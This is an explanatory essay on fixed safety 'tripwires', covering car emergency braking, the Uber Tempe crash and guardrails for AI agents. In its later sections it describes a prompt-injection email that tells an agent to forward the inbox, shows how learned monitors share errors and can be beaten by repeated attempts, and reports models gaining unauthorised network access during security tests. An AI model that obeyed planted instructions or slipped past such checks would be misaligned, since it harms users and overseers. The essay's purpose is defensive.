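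P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= 1/20 × 1/1,000

= 50 in a million

The assessor can catch this mistake by testing the finished controller with the tripwire disconnected. A failure rate of one in 20 would be alarming, and would also suggest that the tripwire has a fault. If training has moved the controller's failures into the blind spot without making them more frequent, the bound still holds. But the tests have to include the situations in the blind spot. If developers train and test in a simulator that leaves those situations out, they will get no warning from training or testing.

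Developers can also remove the controller's incentive to exploit blind spots in the tripwire's lidar. In a simulator, they can base the penalty for breaking safety limits on the true distance to an obstacle, whatever the lidar would have reported. In experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, the controllers that most consistently did well without a safeguard had trained without one, under a penalty for breaking the safety limits. A machine that learns on a real road doesn't have access to the true distances, and may need the tripwire active to protect the people around it.

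## Do false alarms lead people to weaken or disable the tripwire?

Retraining the controller can reduce a tripwire's coverage even if nobody changes the tripwire. People can also weaken the tripwire directly by relaxing its limit, delaying its response or switching it off, and false alarms give them a reason to. Sceptics see this as a shared cause of failure that doesn't appear in wiring diagrams, because the people who want the controller to keep running often also look after the tripwire. Defenders think good design and management can keep false alarms tolerable.

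No choice of limit avoids the problem. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the braking rule described earlier triggers at 21 metres. On a wet road, where the car can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared, the rule would have to trigger at about 31 metres. An engineer who sets the limit at 31 metres will prevent crashes in the rain, but on dry days the car will brake hard for lorries that the network would have stopped behind comfortably.

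### Why nearly all alarms can be false

The simulated lidar rule that Terrosi and colleagues tested ran ten times a second and gave false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of checks. At a rate of 0.5%, 180 of the 36,000 checks in an hour would be false alarms. These cluster, because a stray reflection that lasts a second affects ten checks in a row. If every false alarm lasted that long, there would be 18 separate alarms an hour. Some may have been early warnings, since the researchers counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as false.

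Even 18 false alarms an hour is far too many for a good controller. At an average of 50 km/h, a controller that would crash once in 100,000 km without the tripwire would crash once in 2,000 hours. In that time, the tripwire would raise 36,000 false alarms. If the controller became ten times safer and the tripwire stayed the same, there would be 360,000 false alarms for each crash the controller would have had without it.

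Switching off such a tripwire could be the right decision. If a crash costs $10 million and a needless emergency stop costs $1,000 on average, including delays and the risk of a rear-end collision, 36,000 needless stops cost $36 million. The tripwire would do more harm than good, even if it prevented every crash.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the rule wait for three dangerous readings in a row. If errors on successive checks were independent, three in a row would occur once in eight million checks, or about once in 220 hours. But a reflection that causes one false reading will probably cause the next two as well, so the real improvement may be much smaller. Waiting for two more readings also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

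### Adding false alarms to the risk formula

Littlewood and Rushby's bound for machines that run all the time, given earlier, covers only missed dangers. Their full formula adds false alarms and weights each kind of failure by its cost:

Risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × pB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB × pB2)

The first half is the earlier bound multiplied by c1, the worst-case cost of a missed danger. pB1 is the chance that the tripwire has a fault that could make it miss one. In the second half, c2 is the worst-case cost of a false alarm, and M2 is the rate of false alarms from equipment that the tripwire shares with the controller. pB2 is the chance that the tripwire has a fault that could cause false alarms, and FB is how often it would raise them if it had such a fault.

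A modest claim of perfection may be enough for missed dangers, because the controller rarely gets into danger. In the earlier example, a pB1 of 1 in 1,000 was enough to limit undetected violations to one per million hours. False alarms don't depend on the controller getting into danger, so a faulty tripwire might raise one every hour. pB2 would then have to be one in a million to limit false alarms to the same rate.

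Littlewood and Rushby see two ways to relax that requirement. One is to make false alarms less harmful. A fuel warning like G-VATL's, for example, would only prompt the pilots to check. The other is to test the tripwire for about 3,000 hours. If it raised no false alarms, that would show with 95% confidence that FB is below one in 1,000 hours, and a pB2 of 1 in 1,000 would then be enough.

The lidar rule in the simulation would fail such a test within minutes. For a tripwire like that, pB2 is 1, and engineers can only make false alarms rarer or less disruptive.

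### The crash in Tempe

The formula also assumes that the tripwire is switched on, with the settings the assessors examined. That depends on the people who run the machine, and their incentives can make the tripwire more likely to fail when the controller does. An immature controller often gets into trouble and triggers the tripwire, so its developers have the most reason to loosen the limit when they most need it.

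Uber had weakened several safeguards at once on the self-driving test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car, a converted Volvo, hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it discarded the record of her movement with each change. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h.

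Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second after it detected an emergency that needed hard braking. During that second, the system would check the hazard and calculate another path, or the human operator would take over, although the system gave no alert during the delay. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could have caused needless extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

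Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. Between September 2016 and the crash, other vehicles rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times, though drivers also hit cars that brake for good reasons.

Besides delaying the braking, Uber had limited how quickly it could build up. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. With the limit on build-up, the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h even without the delay, so removing the delay alone would have made little difference. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to about 37 km/h without the delay.

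The closest thing to an independent tripwire in the car was Volvo's own emergency braking, although it was more complex than a distance limit because it had to recognise pedestrians. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The stated reasons were that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Neither reason involved false alarms.

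Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling close to the top speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking worked, so the real result might have been worse. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

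The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was watching a television show on her phone. Uber had two people in each test car until autumn 2017, then switched to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it had increased the risk.

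Uber had separate reasons for delaying the braking, disconnecting Volvo's system and removing the second operator, but it made all three decisions while trying to get its driving system onto the road. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of the three safeguards would have wrongly treated them as independent.

Uber later solved the technical conflict by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo to decide which braking command takes priority. It kept Volvo's braking on and phased out its own delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before the crash. The two systems could therefore work together, but these tests don't show that Uber could have removed the delay at the original speed without more false alarms.

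### Recalls for braking too readily

Carmakers also change safeguards in cars already on the road. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because their camera software could trigger emergency braking too early, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* attributes the early braking to "conservatively tuned" software. Consumer Reports (2026) lists 376 complaints by late April, including four rear-end crashes and four injuries.

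Dealers are installing what Hyundai's *Front View Camera Forward Collision Avoidance (FCA) Logic Improvement (Recall 302)* calls a "logic improvement". Drivers lose nothing if this helps the software distinguish real dangers from harmless objects, but some real emergencies will end worse if it only makes the car brake later. Complaints are a poor guide to the right setting, because owners report a car that brakes for no reason but seldom know when early braking has prevented a crash.

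The Hyundais have human drivers, but driverless cars have had similar trouble. Zoox recalled the software in 258 of its automated driving systems in March 2025. The cars could brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached fast from behind (NHTSA, 2025). In the second case, braking makes a collision more likely. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the cars contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. The driving system commanded the braking, so this was not a tripwire's false alarm, but c2 has to include injuries like these.

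### Keeping the tripwire switched on

Defenders of tripwires suggest using two limits, with a mild response at the outer one and full braking at the inner one. Volvo's system, which works this way, would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact in the Tempe simulation and braked 1.4 seconds before. A driverless car has nobody to warn, but it could slow gently. One second of braking at 2 metres per second squared slows a car from 50 to 43 km/h and shortens its stopping distance from 21 to 16 metres. The car covers 13 metres in that second, so the outer limit would have to be at about 29 metres. False alarms at that distance would be frequent but do little harm. The outer limit doesn't help with a child who steps out 10 metres ahead, or with anything the sensor misses.

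The tripwire can also warn the controller which limit it is about to cross, so that the controller can choose another action before being overridden. The Synergistic Simplex design does this by sending the obstacle's location to the planner. Uber's one-second delay had a similar purpose, since the system used it to look for another path, but the delay used up time needed for braking. To give the controller time to choose again while braking can still work, the first limit has to be set further out. Developers should log these warnings as well as the tripwire's interventions, so that frequent corrections don't go unnoticed.

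Neither design stops a manager from changing the limits, so some defenders want a separate authority to control them. After the Tempe crash, Uber created a safety department, made its operational safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. These changes remove some of the pressure, but a safety team that reports separately doesn't necessarily have a veto over the braking software, and it still works for a company that wants its cars on the road. Whoever controls the settings also needs to see false alarms as well as missed dangers, because a team that hears only about missed dangers may set the limits so tight that someone else switches the tripwire off.

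An outside regulator is more independent but faces the same trade-off. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a stricter standard for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay mainly to missed hazards, because current systems still struggle at high speed and in low light. But the agency also asks for data on false braking and its risks. Much of that data will probably come from the carmakers, so even an outside regulator may depend on the companies it oversees.

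Regular proof tests, in which someone creates a fake danger to check that the tripwire responds, can reveal a tripwire that no longer works. Suppose technicians disconnect a car's tripwire for maintenance and forget to reconnect it once in every 10,000 hours of driving. If the car drives 300 hours a month and is tested monthly, the tripwire will be off for an average of 150 hours each time, or 1.5% of all driving. That alone is 15 times the failure rate of a tripwire that fails on one demand in 1,000. Testing before every ten-hour shift would cut the share of driving with the tripwire off to 0.05%. The tester has to place the fake obstacle just inside the approved limit, because a tripwire with a loosened limit would still respond to a closer obstacle.

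Proof tests are most useful for catching worn-out parts and tripwires that someone disconnected and forgot to reconnect. Uber would have learned nothing from them about Volvo's braking, because it already knew the braking was turned off. Engineers can block self-driving until the tripwire passes its test, so that an operator in a hurry cannot skip it, but anyone with authority over the car's software could remove the block.

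## Do tripwires work around AI agents that act through software?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step of a task and carries it out by calling software tools. It may run commands, pay bills or change server settings, so it can do real damage through software alone. Like the network that drives a car, it is a learned controller, and engineers have started to put fixed rules around it too. The tripwire is a permission rule or a spending limit. Its sensor is a log of the agent's past actions or, better, the next action the agent proposes. The safe state is a refusal or a pause until a person decides.

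Checking a software agent's actions is in some ways easier than braking a car automatically. The agent proposes each action as structured text that names a tool and its settings, so the rule doesn't rely on sensors that fog or dirt can obscure. Most actions can also wait while the rule checks them, whereas emergency braking happens in the last two seconds before a crash. But blocking an action is not always safe. If an agent takes a database offline to repair it and a rule then blocks the restart command, the database stays down.

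### What a spending limit can guarantee

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and the company's bank refuses any transfer that is above $1,000 or would take the day's total above $5,000. However badly the agent behaves, it cannot lose more than $5,000 a day, or $35,000 between weekly checks of the account. We can calculate this bound without estimating how often the model fails. Without the daily limit, the agent could lose $100,000 through a hundred transfers of $1,000. The bank must also apply the daily limit to the whole account, since five agents with separate limits could spend $25,000 a day between them.

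Neither limit helps determine whether a $900 invoice is genuine. Other rules could compare the account number with the supplier's records and check for a matching order. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) sensibly argues that fixed checks help only where the recorded state of the system is enough to decide whether the policy allows an action. In those cases, a check blocks a known forbidden step whenever it triggers, while a better model only makes the step rarer.

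Changes to infrastructure are harder to limit because they have no price. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that must free disk space on a company's servers. It finds a backup folder named "active", assumes the backups in it are still being compiled, and deletes them, but they are the database's only active restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it.

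A static rule could detect such a mistake by forbidding the deletion of backups unless another tested restore point exists, so He and Yu go too far in concluding that static rules cannot. But someone has to think of the rule and write it correctly. The paper's own sample rule for a similar job, named "active-restores-exist", only counts the storage volumes labelled as backups. Deleting every file on a volume would leave that count unchanged, so an agent could empty a backup without breaking the rule.

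### AgentSpec and Progent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. Other responses include stopping the agent and asking the language model to reconsider, though the latter relies on the model that the rule is supposed to guard against.

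Wang and colleagues first tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. They report catching over 90% of the risky programs. Their counts match this if we leave out two kinds of risk for which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw, since the rules then flagged 333 of 364 programs. They inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let those run.

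The second test used an agent that controls a robotic arm. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, and with rules it carried out none. The rules also reduced its success on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. These results show that short rules can express many hazards. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that the tests contained, so the results don't show that an engineer would have thought of those hazards beforehand.

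*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and blocks every tool call that no rule allows. It is mainly meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule for this task allows sending email, so if the agent tries to follow the instruction, Progent blocks the call.

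Writing such a list by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes it and proposes updates as the agent learns what the task involves. A solver, a conventional program that solves logic problems, determines whether an update would allow anything new. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while those that add permissions need approval. In one set of tests, 6% of updates needed approval. Progent is only partly a tripwire because, although its checking procedure is fixed, a language model writes its rules and they can change during the task.

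Shi and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded on two public test sets, AgentDojo and ASB. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, is equivalent to coverage.

| Test set | Agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 97% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% | 94% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% | 93% |
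| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% | 94% |

The GPT-4o agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every new permission. When a person reviewed the permissions properly on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of the tools the task needed.

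Coverage was slightly lower for the two models that resisted most attacks without the rules. The attacks that succeed against a more resistant model may also be harder for the rules to stop, but so few attacks succeeded that the difference could be due to chance.

*Sapien* (2026), which describes another rule-enforcement system, points out that the usual tests mix up the effect of the rules with the model's own resistance. Weak rules can look good around a model that ignores most attacks. *Sapien* measures the rules better by testing whether they would allow an attack if the agent tried to carry it out. One check replays a known attack, and another has a second AI agent search for a harmful sequence of actions that the rules permit. Nuclear reviewers reason similarly when they assume that the complex system has failed and examine what remains.

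The guarantee also depends on the list of permissions being correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. It adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker who gets the agent to give its user a false answer breaks no rule.

### Fixed rules compared with learned monitors

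Instead of writing a rule, a developer can have a second language model check whether each proposed action is safe. This monitor might identify what the "active" backup folder contains. But it was trained on much the same text as the agent, so it may make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, it compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies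 and had different designs.

Suppose a monitor works out each answer itself and accepts the agent's answer only if the two match. It will then miss an error only when it has made the same one. If the monitor is wrong on half the questions the agent gets wrong, it will let through about 17% of the agent's errors when their wrong answers match as often as expected by chance, and 30% when they match at the rate Kim and colleagues found.

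Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, as measured by a score that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

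Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested agents taking actions. A more recent study with current models, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It found that monitors reading the same source of evidence could fail together, and that adding a rule engine, which is immune to persuasion, restored the conditions for approving payments safely without blocking good ones.

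A fixed rule also has the advantage of giving the same answer every time. If a learned monitor has an independent 2% chance of missing each harmful attempt, an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one through. A correct spending limit blocks a forbidden transfer however many times the attacker repeats it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that, under repeated attack, the success rate against learned guardrails therefore approaches 100%, while the rate against a sound fixed check levels off at whatever the policy permits. Most of the remaining harm comes from manipulating the agent into doing something permitted but wrong, such as paying the $900 fake invoice.

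A fixed rule loses context and also makes the agent less useful. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* attributes most of this loss of usefulness to incomplete policies, which block legitimate actions that nobody thought to list. Sending every blocked action to a person doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who gets too many requests starts to approve them carelessly. The paper recommends human approval only behind a fixed check, with a fixed limit on the number of requests so that an attacker can't wear the reviewer down.

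### Panels of models for infrastructure changes

He and Yu try to combine a fixed check with learned judgement in a design they call semantic quorum assurance. An agent cannot change the infrastructure directly. It submits a proposal with its evidence to a panel of two, four or seven models, each with a role such as security auditor or database administrator. A fixed program, the gate, carries out the change only if it receives valid signed votes from the correct panel.

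The size of the panel depends on a risk score. The main part of this score takes the highest of several measures instead of their average, so an irreversible deletion can score high even if the data are not sensitive. Each vote to approve counts for the model's weight (w) multiplied by a confidence figure (c) based on its past accuracy. The panel approves if:

sum of w × c over the approving models ≥ threshold

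For example, with four models, each with weight 1 and confidence 0.9, three approvals add up to 2.7 and four to 3.6, so a threshold of 3 would require all four to approve. Riskier changes have higher thresholds, and some roles can veto a change regardless of the total.

He and Yu tested the design on made-up changes to servers, databases and access permissions, based partly on patterns in public incidents. The main results cover 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, each run five times.

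| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Fixed rules did worst at stopping unsafe changes, though they also rejected the fewest safe ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the rules received only the request and its labels, while the panels could also read the agent's evidence and the current state of the system. A rule that could check whether another backup existed would probably have missed fewer dangers. The 34.7% figure is also slightly odd. Fixed rules should give the same answer in all five runs and so miss a whole number of the 120 unsafe changes, but 34.7% of 120 is about 41.6.

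The panel that used a single model was no better than one model checking itself, although this may be because the panel's model was small. Variety in the panel mattered more than its size. When He and Yu removed the requirement for different kinds of models and roles from the full design, the share of unsafe changes it approved rose from 0.3% to 6.9%.

That 0.3% is about two mistakes in 600 runs, and it depends on the models not failing together. In a simulation, He and Yu varied the correlation between the models' failures. The panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes with no correlation, 0.8% with a correlation of 0.5, and 8.4% when the failures were perfectly correlated. An operator has to estimate the correlation from past decisions, and the paper used 100 changes to do this, 30 of them unsafe. A model that wrongly approves one unsafe change in ten would make about three mistakes on those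 30, too few to estimate how often it fails together with another model. Butler and Finelli's objection to testing for independence applies here too.

The gate itself is a tripwire. If it works as designed and controls every route to the infrastructure, it guarantees only that no change happens without the required votes. The votes can still be wrong, as He and Yu acknowledge.

### When an AI system writes the tripwire

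A fixed rule doesn't learn while it runs, but a language model may have written it. If the same model also wrote the agent's code, the rule and the code can contain the same misunderstanding. Ron and colleagues found that when coding agents write the same program, their versions tend to fail on the same inputs.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. On new cases, the rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some rules failed because they covered only the sensitive files named in the examples, not similar ones. For the robotic arm, the model turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios but did not specify the correct behaviour at traffic lights. Hand-written rules had handled all eight.

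These are failures of the rules, and the tests did not examine whether the agent would fail in the same places. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure that, based on Eckhardt and Lee's theory:

ratio = share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses ÷ share of flaws from other sources that it misses

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose an AI-written tripwire misses 5% of the dangerous actions that testers planted, but 20% of those caused by flaws in code the same AI wrote. The ratio is then 4, and an engineer who relied on the planted tests would expect only a quarter of the misses that actually occur.

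Ghanem points out that two companies can have this problem without knowing it, because both may license the same model. Their teams would meet the usual standards for independent checking and still share blind spots. He expects conventional analysis tools and formal proofs to restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. His wider claim, that systems from one AI family fail together when they build, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis.

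In Progent's tests, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote its permissions, which is the arrangement Ghanem worries about. The solver is a safeguard here because it can detect a new permission without understanding the email that prompted it. But it compares each list of permissions only with the previous one, so it cannot detect that the first list allowed too much. Attack success also depended on which model wrote the permissions, ranging from 1% to just under 5% when Shi and colleagues tried other models.

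A short rule has the advantage that a person can read all of it, even when an AI wrote it. The rule about transfers to family members takes only a few lines, but the reader also has to check the code that determines who counts as family, because a misunderstanding is more likely there.

### Agents that look for a way round

A car's controller may end up in a tripwire's blind spot by chance or through training, but a capable agent may look for one during a task. Newer models may do this less. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest Mythos model is better at staying inside its sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software.

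Littlewood and Rushby assume, as a worst case, that an imperfect tripwire fails every time the controller does. This may be close to the truth when the controller is an agent that searches for faults. A tripwire that is right 999 times in 1,000 would then give much less protection than one would expect from its failure rate.

Defenders of tripwires reply that a limit outside the agent's reach does not depend on the agent's cooperation. The bank's daily limit runs on the bank's computers, and nothing the agent decides or writes can raise it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* similarly argues that fixed checks protect equally well however easily someone can mislead the model. Such a limit is more independent of the agent than a second language model can be, and it should remain so if a more capable model replaces the agent's current one.

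The reply is sound if the agent cannot edit the rule or the records it reads, and if every route to the harmful action passes through the check. Real systems meet the second condition to different degrees. Progent can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools. This setup is easy to install, but Shi and colleagues warn that it does not cover tools built into the agent. The design by He and Yu is stricter because the agent never holds the credentials needed to change anything.

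Someone also has to set the limit up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Testers could run the software equivalent of a proof test by attempting a forbidden action, such as a transfer of $1,001, from the place where the agent runs and confirming that the bank refuses it. This takes seconds, so they could repeat it after every change to the agent or its connections.
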